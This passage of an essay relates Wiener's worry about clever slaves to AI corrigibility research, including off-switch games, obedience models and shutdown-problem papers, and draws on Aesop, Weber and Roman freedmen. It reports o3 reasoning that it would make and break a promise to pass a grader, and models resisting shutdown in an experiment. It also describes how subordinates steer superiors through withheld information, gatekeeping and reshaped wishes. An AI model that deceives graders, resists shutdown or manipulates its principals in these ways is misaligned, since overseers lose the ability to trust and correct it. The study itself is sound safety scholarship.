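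The difficult cases are those in which an order conflicts with its apparent purpose and the model is confident that it understands the purpose. Wiener's insistent slave could likewise claim that his way of ploughing serves the purpose of his orders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model how to make hard decisions.

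A model can understand what its principals want and still not do it. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late version of o3 recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, that an honest refusal would fail them, and that it would therefore make the promise and break it. In its own reasoning, it called this deception. The model already understood its orders and their purpose, so better understanding would not have helped.

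### Servants who want to serve

A Roman who bought a Greek philosopher had to overcome wishes the man already had, whereas someone who builds a servant can try to choose its wishes. If that worked, the servant would have no hidden resentment to use its intelligence for, which is the most human reason to expect a clever slave to disobey. Whether it would be right to build such a servant is a separate question.

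The philosopher Steve Petersen defended designing robots to want to serve people in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). Harris notes that Petersen called the topic "strangely neglected" but had missed much earlier writing on legal rights for machines. Petersen supposes that people could build robots about as intelligent as themselves that want to do the laundry. Such a robot is not a slave in the ordinary sense, because nobody forces it to act against its will. Critics object that the same reasoning would allow scientists to engineer human beings who are eager to serve, which most people find appalling. Petersen replies that few ethical theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the explanations they do offer don't carry over to robots. For instance, one might say that a human embryo would otherwise have grown up with aims of its own, but this doesn't apply to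 the laundry robot, which would otherwise not have existed.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would prefer that nobody build robots to which people could have obligations. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that people own robots completely and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, so people must take responsibility for what robots do. She also argued that treating a robot as a companion wastes time and concern that real people need. By "slave" she meant a servant that is property and not a person, but she has since regretted the word because nobody can separate it from its human history. Her ideal robot is close to Samuel's machine without a will, which becomes harder to build as training produces more aims that nobody chose.

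Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), object to cheerful servants in particular. They recall the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that was bred to want to be eaten, and they imagine a conscious space probe that is delighted to burn up in the sun for science. They argue that if an AI system deserves as much moral consideration as a human, its designers should give it a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to reconsider its values. The probe's happiness doesn't excuse its designers, who have made it care too little about its own life. Adam Bales argues similarly in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

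Petersen's side can reply that nobody chooses their initial desires, which come from genes and upbringing. That is true, but it would be a weak defence for parents who raised a child to want only to do their housework. The parents' wrong seems to lie in shaping the child's desires for their own convenience. These objections apply only if some AI systems have moral status, which none of these writers shows.

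If intelligence and obedience conflict, the objections to designing AI to obey make Wiener's problem harder to avoid. A servant with self-respect and the freedom to reconsider its values might one day refuse to serve. Designers who gave AI these traits, as Schwitzgebel and Garza advise, would deliberately restore some of the independence that Wiener feared. If they instead tried to ensure obedience, they would be doing what Bales condemns.

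A different complaint is that the comparison adopts the slaveholder's point of view. When Wiener asked whether slavery was effective, he meant effective for the owner. Wagman and Parks (2021), in *Beyond the Command*, don't discuss Wiener, but they object to designers who treat machines as slaves. They argue that a customer who shouts orders at Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, acts as the owner of something with a woman's voice, and that building human-like machines to be subservient makes the master-slave relation seem legitimate. They want designers to treat machines as potential equals and stop assuming that people should control them.

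Wagman and Parks support this with theory and works of art, but they don't measure whether shouting at a loudspeaker makes anyone treat people worse. Giving up the assumption of control would also be a serious risk with a model like the late version of o3. But even if their proposal is a bad one, their complaint exposes a weakness in Wiener's reasoning. An owner whose clever slave won't obey him will probably blame the slave's cleverness, though the slave himself would probably have blamed his enslavement. By setting the cruelty aside, Wiener left out the most obvious reason for an intelligent man in that position not to want to obey.

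## When an abler servant has reason to defer

Even a servant who has no grievance and wants only what is good for his master has to decide when to defer, which means leaving a decision to someone else when he could act on his own judgement. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a small mathematical model of this choice, with a robot as the servant, to find out whether a machine could have a reason of its own to let people switch it off.

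The robot is considering one action, such as booking an expensive hotel for its owner. It wants whatever is best for her, but it is unsure how much the booking is worth to her, and she can't write down her preferences in full. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

If she judges correctly, waiting is worth at least as much as acting at once or switching off. When the booking would be good for her, she allows it, and the robot achieves as much as if it had acted at once. When the booking would be bad, she stops it, and the result is zero, as if the robot had switched itself off. The robot doesn't need to know which case it is in. As long as it thinks both are possible, waiting is strictly better than either alternative, even if it is 99% sure that the booking would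 be good for her.

The argument depends on the robot treating her decision to switch it off as evidence of what she wants. Lightning could also switch it off, but a lightning strike isn't evidence of her preferences about hotels, so the robot would have good reason to protect itself from lightning.

### A surer servant and a fallible master

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the owner with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), which is 20p − 10. Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 10p, because she stops every bad action. At p = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

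Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε, which simplifies to 10(p − ε). Waiting beats acting only if ε is below 1 − p.

| How sure the robot is (p) | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
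| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Since 1 − p is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, the robot defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that it depends on five statistics.

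Unequal stakes can make the limit much stricter. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives the example of a robot that thinks a hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its owner, with all values equally likely. The robot sees a 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel, but it should still book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, because a wrong refusal would lose her 45 on average and a wrong approval only 5.

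Neth also points out that listening is different from deferring. If the robot from the table at p = 0.9 has an owner who errs 20% of the time, and she says no, it should still think it 69% likely that the action is good. It might be willing to hear her opinion and still act against it.

This leads to Wiener's conclusion without requiring the servant to have a will of his own. If intelligence makes the servant surer while the master remains as fallible as before, this kind of deference shrinks, even with perfect congruence. The master may still be better off. If the robot really is right 99% of the time, its owner would endorse nearly everything it does without asking. But she loses the ability to reverse its decisions, which matters most if the robot misjudges its own reliability. Suppose it believes that p is 0.99 when p is really 0.6, and she errs 10% of the time. The robot acts alone and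 earns her 2 on average, when waiting would have earned her 5.

Making the robot doubt everything doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. They also concede that in their model the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

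Consulting even a perfect judge is worthwhile only if her judgement adds more value than asking takes away. In the example, it adds 10(1 − p) to the value of acting, which is 4 at p = 0.6 but only 0.1 at p = 0.99. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes one penalty for asking and another for overseeing, so asking is a net loss when the human simply lets the action go ahead.

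### The cost of pure obedience

A designer could avoid these calculations by building a robot that always obeys. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out what would be lost by doing so. In its model, a human gives a robot a series of orders. She tends to choose well but sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. One robot follows every order. Another uses all her orders so far to estimate what she values, then does whatever is best by that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else.

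If the second robot has a correct model of her and makes the best possible estimate of what she wants, it does at least as well as the obedient one on average. It can do better only by disobeying, because whenever it obeys, the two robots do the same thing. Eventually it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. The worse she is at giving orders, the more it gains in the end, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

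These gains depend on the model being right. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose model left out features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Suppose a robot compares hotels only by price and distance. If its owner keeps choosing quiet hotels, her choices will look like mistakes, and the robot will overrule her. Wiener's insistent slave may be in the same position if his owner's way of ploughing looks foolish to him only because he has overlooked something the owner cares about.

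Robots whose models included irrelevant features, by contrast, were more obedient than they needed to be, but they still did better than robots that obeyed blindly. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model, and towards obedience until the models are good. They also suggest having the robot obey its first ten orders regardless of its own judgement, while recording how many its model can explain individually. If the model often fails to explain them, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

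### When each side knows something the other does not

The discussion so far has assumed that the owner knows everything relevant that the robot knows, which is odd when the servant is abler. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation. They found that even when a robot shares all the goals of a perfectly rational human, it should sometimes act without asking her.

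In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
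| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When the assistant always asked, she refused legacy code on version 1.0, where it works well, because it might have been modern. Now legacy code runs without her approval, and she knows that any code the assistant asks about is modern.

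The assistant could tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without making the outcome worse. But they also show that when its messages are limited, letting it say slightly more can make it defer less. A large capability gap probably has the same effect as a limit on messages, because an owner who can't follow a full explanation takes in only part of it.

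They also prove that an assistant never needs to ask a human if it already has the human's relevant information. A Greek philosopher who knew everything his master knew, including his master's wishes, would be in this position.

Educating the master, a seemingly obvious remedy for a capability gap, can lead the servant to ask less often. In another version of the example there are three operating systems, and at first the woman knows only the first digit of her version number. The assistant does best by always asking. Once she knows the full number, it does best by running one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. If both play optimally, the extra knowledge never makes the pair worse off. But Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case less deference could be a real loss.

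### Deference that does not depend on doubt

The robots in these games defer because they might be wrong. A corrigible AI system is supposed to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by its principals even when it is sure that it is right. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for goals that would make an agent shut down safely when someone pressed a button, give it no reason to prevent or cause the button press, and make it build the same behaviour into any new systems it created. No proposal they examined met all these conditions. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the paper's best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

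In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) made the difficulty more precise by proving that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Roughly, an agent that cares only about outcomes has a reason to keep people away from the button if it expects a better outcome from staying on, and to press the button itself if it expects a better outcome from being off. Thornley also found, according to an abstract of the paper, that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

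In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes removing the preference that causes the trouble by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect three coins than two in a five-step run, but it has no preference between a five-step run and a two-step one. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

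In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward that penalised them for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. In simple grid worlds, the agents learned to choose almost evenly between the lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this training makes agents much less useful. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more and reach a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but the trained agent does so only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Some of this loss is deliberate, since the aim was an agent that wouldn't delay its shutdown to collect coins. But some ways of lasting longer, such as recharging a battery, are harmless, and indifference to those would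 be a real drawback.

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows much about catastrophes, because the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog likes to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. A request to shut down likewise gives an agent a reason to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous. An agent that cares about human preferences has a further reason to comply.

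The first reason is the same as the reasoning in the off-switch game and has the same weakness, since a machine that trusts its own judgement far more than ours will learn little from our request. Higher stakes strengthen the case for deferring. In the worked example at p = 0.99, waiting is better than acting only if the owner errs less than 1% of the time, but if a bad action would lose her 500 instead of 10, the limit rises to about 34%. That supports Thorstad, provided that the machine recognises the catastrophe as possible and counts it as a loss. The second reason assumes that the machine already cares about doing as people ask, which is much of what designers are trying to achieve.

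Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models released in 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 almost stopped, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Schlatter's experiment didn't test what a model would do if it was confident that the order was a mistake.

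In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility in every setting where a machine can shut down, tamper with its own reward, or enter states that people consider catastrophic but that earn it a positive reward. He instead gives the machine five goals in order of priority: to wait for human approval, to keep the off switch working, to tell the truth, to avoid irreversible effects and, last, to do its task. He weights them so unequally that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait.

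In a single round of the off-switch game, this machine always waits, however sure it is and whatever either side knows. Waiting can lead to a worse result than acting, as Milli and colleagues identified. At p = 0.9, with an owner who errs 20% of the time, waiting has an expected payoff of 7, compared with 8 for acting. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to machines that create others, with a limited chance of failure if training gets each goal approximately right. That training is the hard part. The late version of o3, for example, learned to please its grader. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining doubt about human wishes, gaps in the machine's preferences like those Thornley proposes, and priorities that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh.

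Nayebi proves that there is also no general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a procedure could determine whether any given program will ever stop running, and Alan Turing showed that this problem, known as the halting problem, is unsolvable in general. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi shows that a machine can be corrigible and still do harm on balance, or be beneficial without being corrigible. His proof that his own design benefits people assumes that the overseer switches the machine off whenever she has reason to expect harm. She may depend on the machine for much of her information about possible harm, so it matters that he ranked telling the truth above doing the task.

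## How a subordinate without authority directs a superior

A subordinate who always lets his superior stop him, as Nayebi's machine does, can still greatly influence her decisions. He can choose what she finds out, control which options and people reach her, use the freedom her orders leave him, become hard to replace, or change what she wants. Any of these can give him real authority even though she keeps all the formal authority.

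### What the master gets to hear

The *Anonymous Life of Aesop* (1961, translated by Lloyd Daly) is a comic ancient biography of the Greek slave who told fables. Nobody knows who first wrote it, or when or where, according to the introduction to another translation, *Life of Aesop* (2018). Early in the story, Aesop works on a country estate and cannot speak. Two fellow slaves eat the master's figs and blame him. When the master sends for him, Aesop gestures for warm water, drinks it and vomits only water. The other two then have to do the same, and they vomit up the figs.

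Later the goddess Isis gives Aesop the power of speech, and he scolds the overseer, Zenas, for thrashing a slave who has done nothing wrong. Zenas is afraid of losing his post, so he rides to the city and tells the master that Aesop is slandering them both. Without hearing from anyone else, the master tells Zenas to sell Aesop or give him away, and to beat him to death if no one will take him.

Zenas knew what had happened in the field, but his master did not. He left out the thrashing, made up a slander against the master, and let the master draw the conclusion and give the order. The lie about the figs failed because the master heard the accused, and a second witness would probably have stopped Zenas too. Even without a witness, the master could have asked himself what Zenas stood to gain.

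### An expert with a known bias

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how far that kind of reasoning can protect a decision-maker who knows less than her adviser but reasons perfectly. Suppose a landowner must decide how much to spend on repairing her farm. Her steward knows the right sum, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 million sesterces. He wants her to spend 0.1 million more than the right sum, because the builder gives him a cut. She knows about the cut, but she can't check what he tells her, and he faces no penalty for lying.

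The superior can't rely on exact figures from her subordinate. If she did, he would say 0.6 when the right sum was 0.5, and get what he wanted. If she allowed for this by subtracting 0.1, he would say 0.7, and so on without end.

She can still believe the steward if he is vague. Suppose he says only that the right sum is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and she spends the midpoint of the range he names, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the right sum is 0.2, he would like her to spend 0.3. The truth gets him 0.15, which is 0.15 too low, but a lie would get him 0.65, which is 0.35 too high, so he tells the truth. The ranges divide at 0.3 because when that is the right sum he wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. His advice is more precise when he recommends spending little, against his own interest.

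The number of ranges the subordinate can credibly distinguish depends on his bias. If the bias is below 1/12, he can distinguish at least three. If it is 1/4 or more, the superior can't believe anything he says.

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) compares this kind of advice with letting the expert decide. With a bias of 0.1, the landowner's average squared error (the squared difference between what she spends and what she should have spent) is as follows.

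| How the landowner decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Alone, always spending 0.5 | 0.083 |
| After hearing "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" | 0.031 |
| By letting the steward choose | 0.010 |
| By letting him choose any sum up to 0.9 | 0.009 |

Letting him choose does her little harm, because he uses everything he knows and always overspends by the same 0.1. If she keeps the decision, she has to guess within a range that may be 0.7 wide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegating is better much more generally, as long as the conflict of interest is small enough relative to what the principal doesn't know. Keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. In the landowner's case, delegation beats deciding alone even when the bias is a little above 0.25 and the steward can tell her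 nothing credible.

As long as she keeps the decision, though, the steward's bias does not get him any extra spending on average. She always chooses the average of the sums that his words could mean. She often spends the wrong amount on a particular repair, but over many repairs she spends 0.5 on average, as she would if she knew everything. The steward loses by this too, since her spending is usually further from what he wants than if she had let him choose. He gets his way only when she hands him the decision, and she does that knowing he will spend more than she would.

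Deimen and Szalay (2017) found that listening to an expert can be better than delegating to one when the expert also chooses what to investigate, because an expert who has to persuade someone may learn things useful to both. In an earlier model by Deimen and Szalay (2016), listening and delegating have the same outcome, and "the informed party gets its way", whoever has formal authority. *Accept or Reject* also finds no difference between the two when an uninformed principal can only say yes or no to a project.

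### Listeners who believe what they hear

Unlike Wiener's Roman, who is less intelligent than his slave, this landowner is only less informed. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) comes closer to the Roman's situation by adding listeners who believe what an adviser tells them.

Suppose the steward looks after many farms that all need the same repairs, and he cares about the average that their owners spend. Half of them believe exactly what he says. The rest know that he exaggerates and can work out by how much. If the right sum is 0.5 and he wants the average to be 0.6, he says 0.7. The credulous owners spend 0.7, the others subtract 0.2 and spend 0.5, and the average is 0.6. In general he exaggerates by his bias, here 0.1, divided by the proportion of owners who believe him, so if only a tenth believed him he would add 1.0. Kartik and colleagues assume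 that the sums have no upper limit, which leaves him room to do this. He has no reason to exaggerate more, because the credulous owners would then spend too much even for him.

The credulous owners here are worse off than they would be if everyone were credulous. The steward would then say 0.6, everyone would spend 0.6, and each would have a squared error of 0.01, the same as an owner who let him decide. When half of the owners learn to see through him, their error falls to zero, but the error of the other half rises to 0.04. Ottaviani concludes that educating some investors could leave investors worse off on average.

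An owner whom the steward knows to be credulous also does better than Crawford and Sobel's perfect reasoner, whose error was 0.031. According to Ottaviani, a rational principal would do best to commit to being naive, if she could. So poor reasoning is not necessarily a handicap when the adviser's interests are close to one's own, but it becomes one as they move apart. At a bias of 0.5, the credulous owner's squared error is 0.25, while a careful owner can ignore the steward and keep hers to 0.083.

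Credulity also gives outsiders a reason to corrupt the adviser. A builder who bribed the steward would sell more repairs on average if some owners were credulous, but not if every owner reasoned perfectly and kept the power to decide.

Human advisers may have scruples about deceiving a superior. *Deceptive Communication* reports an experiment in which people with a conflict of interest preferred evasion to outright lies, especially when they could tell part of the truth. They did not want to deceive others or to appear deceptive. A master who relies on such scruples can still be misled by what his adviser leaves out.

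### Which options reach the customer

A subordinate who draws up the list of options can be truthful about everything on it. Chung and Harbaugh studied a game in which an expert, such as a salesman, recommends one of two products to a customer who may also buy nothing. Suppose one product is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing, but she doesn't know which is which. Keeping her money is worth 6. Without advice, either product is worth 5 on average, so she keeps her money. If the salesman earns the same commission on both, he has no reason to lie about which is better, so she believes him and buys the one he recommends.

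Both gain from this. But if the shop next door sells something worth 15 to her, he has a strong incentive not to mention it, and nothing he said was false.

The expert's power over a customer depends on her not looking elsewhere. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, people behaved largely as the theory predicts. When decision-makers know that the expert gains more from one option, they partly discount a recommendation for it and are more likely to choose neither option. A customer who suspects that the expert's list of options is too short can also ask what is missing, if she thinks to.

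### The dilettante and his officials

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that most rulers are in a similar position with their officials. He wrote in *Economy and Society* that a political master is a "dilettante" facing an expert when he deals with a trained official. Weber thought this was normally true whether the master was a king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people with the right to remove officials. His wife Marianne published the book in 1921/22, after his death (Sager and Rosser, *Weberian Bureaucracy*, 2021).

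Officials can increase this advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Weber accepted that diplomats and armies need some secrecy, but he thought officials defend the "official secret" far beyond where it is justified and welcome a badly informed parliament. One of his examples is the Persian shah's treasury officials, who made budgeting a secret doctrine and even used a secret script.

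Weber concluded that an absolute monarch is in some ways weaker than a constitutional one. A constitutional king hears public criticism of his officials, while an absolute monarch depends on the officials themselves for information. This fits the story of Zenas, whose master had nobody else to ask. Weber supported his conclusion with well-chosen examples rather than a count of cases, so his argument is better evidence of how officials can gain control than of how often they do.

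Control of access combines control of information with control of options. Zhao Gao, a eunuch at the court of China's second emperor, used it to cut his master off from the other ministers. In Weber's milder example, constitutional government required everything to pass through the prime minister before it reached the monarch, which put the monarch largely under the prime minister's tutelage. A ruler can get rid of a gatekeeper much more easily than he can read everything himself. Kaiser Wilhelm II fought his chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, over the principle that everything must go through the prime minister first. Bismarck was out of office by March 1890, but Weber says that Wilhelm soon had to give up his attack on the principle.

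Weber also described how rulers tried to protect themselves. Many set up councils in which experts argued in front of them, so that each expert kept the others in check. Frederick William I of Prussia almost never attended his ministers' meetings. He had them write to him and replied with notes in the margin.

### The slave who cooked one lentil

Subordinates have to carry out a ruler's orders and fill in whatever the orders leave open, and the ruler usually sees only the result. Weber says that Frederick the Great's decrees on abolishing serfdom came to nothing because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

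Aesop defeats his master's orders by following them to the letter. His master is Xanthus, a philosopher on the island of Samos, who complains soon after buying him that he "didn't realize I had bought myself a master". Xanthus tells him to do nothing more or less than he is told, and Aesop decides to give him "a lesson in how to give orders". Xanthus tells him to bring the oil flask to the baths, and Aesop brings it empty. When Xanthus tells him to "cook lentil" for guests, he cooks one lentil. When Xanthus asks for something to drink for men straight from the bath, he fills the jug from the bathtub.

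Purple Motes' *Aesop Romance* calls this an early example of working to rule. Aesop also uses it for his own purposes. At another dinner, Xanthus gives him food to take home "to her who loves me". Xanthus's wife has mocked Aesop and trampled on his vegetables, so he shows her the food and then feeds it to the dog. The wife goes home to her parents. Aesop argues that he obeyed, since the dog would stay however badly Xanthus beat her, while the wife had threatened to leave over a dinner.

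Aesop does exactly what his master asked for, as the monkey's paw does in Wiener's article, but Aesop knows what his master meant. Xanthus could not have told from the lentil alone whether he had bought a fool or an enemy. Clearer orders would help only with a fool, since an enemy would look for the next loophole.

Xanthus quickly finds out what Aesop has done, because Aesop brings him the lentil on a spoon. He can also beat Aesop, and he steals a pig's foot from the cooking pot to create an excuse. Aesop's literal obedience protects him, since he has always done as he was told. He remarks that he would have served Xanthus properly if Xanthus had not laid down the law so literally. Discretion gives a subordinate much more power when the results take years to appear, as they would with serfdom, or when the master can't tell a bad result from bad luck.

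The *Life* is a comedy in which the slave nearly always wins the argument. It suggests what ancient readers found funny, and perhaps what some owners feared, but it can't show how real slaves treated their masters.

### What Hegel's bondsman can and cannot do

Xanthus could always sell Aesop, but a master who can't manage without his servant can't credibly threaten to. Masters usually become this dependent gradually. A master hands over a task because the servant does it better, then gets out of practice, and each year taking it back would be harder. This can happen even to a sensible, hardworking master. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the owner had less than half as much to gain from informing herself once she had a good manager.

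The most famous account of a master who depends on his servant is in the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). Hegel starts from the idea that people are fully conscious of themselves only if someone else recognizes them. Two people who both demand recognition begin a fight to the death, which ends when one gives in to save his life and becomes the other's bondsman. A summary published by EPFL, a Swiss university, explains that the lord still doesn't get the recognition he fought for, because the bondsman is not free to give it.

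The lord then lives on what the bondsman makes, enjoying things he has not worked on. The bondsman shapes those things and comes to see his own mind in them. The lord's apparent independence rests on the bondsman's work and the bondsman's opinion of him.

The bondsman gains a better understanding of himself, but the lord can still give him orders and punish him. According to an article published by Cambridge University Press, Marxists, though not Marx himself, took a reversal of the two positions to be one of the book's main messages. The article adds that recent Hegel scholars have denied that the chapter is about social practices or history, and that some read it as about a relation within a single mind.

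Even if Hegel did mean real households, he would have shown only that the lord needs the bondsman's work, and needing someone's work does not always give that person power. Weber pointed out that if being indispensable were enough to give people power, slaves would have ruled wherever free men thought work was dishonourable. An estate could not run without its slaves, but the owner could replace any one of them, and the slaves could not safely stop work together. Dependence gives a subordinate power when he is irreplaceable and can credibly withhold something his superior needs. A learned slave who alone understood his owner's accounts might have had this power, though his owner could still have him whipped.

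Modern officials have a stronger position than slaves. Weber thought chaos would follow if they stopped work, because the public could not improvise replacements. But he also observed that their organisation will work for anyone who gains control of it, so an occupying army needs to change only the people at the top. Bismarck had made his fellow ministers thoroughly dependent on him, and when he retired he was surprised to see them carry on untroubled. Monarchs could also replace officials who became inconvenient by promoting from a steady supply of ambitious juniors.

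### Changing what the master wants

A subordinate who hides information or exploits a loophole works around his superior's wishes. If he can change her wishes instead, she will sincerely order what he would have chosen, and comparing her decisions with her wishes will reveal nothing wrong.

Aesop tries this on his first day in Xanthus's house. Xanthus's wife has dreamed of a beautiful new slave, and when she sees Aesop she demands her dowry back so that she can leave. Aesop accuses her of wanting a handsome slave to take to bed and of disgracing her husband, a philosopher. She decides she had better make peace with him. He then explains away her dream with a story about why Zeus sends people false dreams as well as true ones, and she accepts him.

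Her change of heart does not last, and the vegetables are trampled soon afterwards. Aesop calls what he did browbeating, and people who give in to pressure may go back to wanting the same things once it stops. A young prince's tutor can probably have a deeper effect, since he has years to work and few earlier opinions to overcome. Researchers have measured how far AI systems can shift people's opinions in conversation. An adult with friends, books and long experience does not get all her reasons for wanting things from a single adviser.

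It is hard to say when such a change injures the superior. A good test is whether she would have agreed to it if she had known beforehand how the adviser would bring it about. This is better than asking whether she would endorse the resulting decision, because the adviser has already altered her answer to that question, as Jeeves may have done with Bertie. Someone who takes lessons to learn to enjoy difficult music would have agreed to the change beforehand, but Xanthus's wife presumably would not have.

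### Cleverness, information and position

Much of this would work for a subordinate no cleverer than his superior. Zenas succeeded by reaching his master first. The landowner in Crawford and Sobel's model reasons as well as anyone can, and still does best to let her steward decide. Bismarck was unusually able, but his office gave him control of the papers. Officials can ignore a decree if they are out of the ruler's sight. A superior comes to depend on a subordinate only when the subordinate has some skill or knowledge the superior lacks, but this may be no more than practice, and even a dull clerk is difficult to dismiss if only he knows where the records are.

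Exploiting credulity does require the steward to reason better than the owner, because a credulous owner fails to work out why he says what he says. She could have the same facts as a careful owner and still overspend. A cleverer person can more easily change someone's wishes against her interests, but flatterers of ordinary intelligence have done it by staying close to their target for a long time.

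A subordinate's advantage in reasoning matters more when the master tries to regain control. The master can get the information he lacks by demanding the accounts, meeting the people his secretary turned away or hiring a second steward. But he then has to understand the accounts and judge between the two stewards, and if he can't, he again has to trust one of them.

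## Learned slaves and freedmen in Rome

Wiener assumed that many Romans owned a Greek whose thinking they could not follow. Rich Romans certainly owned educated people, who taught their children, wrote their letters, kept their accounts and treated their illnesses. Owners often freed such slaves. A freedman usually became a Roman citizen but still had obligations to his former owner, now his patron, and many freedmen went on doing the same work.

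Suetonius's *On Grammarians*, in J. C. Rolfe's 1914 translation, gives short lives of twenty teachers of language and literature. Fourteen had been slaves, and some writers believed a fifteenth had been too. The best were expensive. Lutatius Daphnis's buyer paid 700,000 sesterces for him, and Daphnis soon gained his freedom. An older translation, Project Gutenberg's *The Lives of the Twelve Caesars, Volume 13*, gives the price as 200,000. By comparison, the emperor Augustus paid the freedman Verrius Flaccus 100,000 a year to teach his grandsons.

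Only two of the fourteen clearly came from Greece. When Suetonius describes their dealings with owners and patrons, he mostly records loyalty. Lenaeus had run away as a boy and later offered his master the price of his freedom, but his master freed him without payment because of his learning. After his patron Pompey died, Lenaeus wrote a savage satire on a historian who had insulted Pompey. Cornelius Epicadus finished the autobiography that the dictator Sulla had left incomplete. Suetonius describes none of the fourteen as the real ruler of a household, though he was writing about teaching and books and might have left that out.

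Cicero relied on the judgement of his secretary, the freedman Tiro, but could also correct it. In one letter he calls Tiro the standard for his own writings, then complains about Tiro's use of an adverb. An editor's note in the 1883 edition of Suetonius's *Divus Claudius* cites Cicero's affectionate letters to Tiro as a sign of how highly patrons could value a freedman. A patient was less able to correct his doctor. When Augustus was dangerously ill in 23 BC, the freedman Antonius Musa prescribed cold baths, and Augustus did as he was told and recovered.

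### Philosophers who had been slaves

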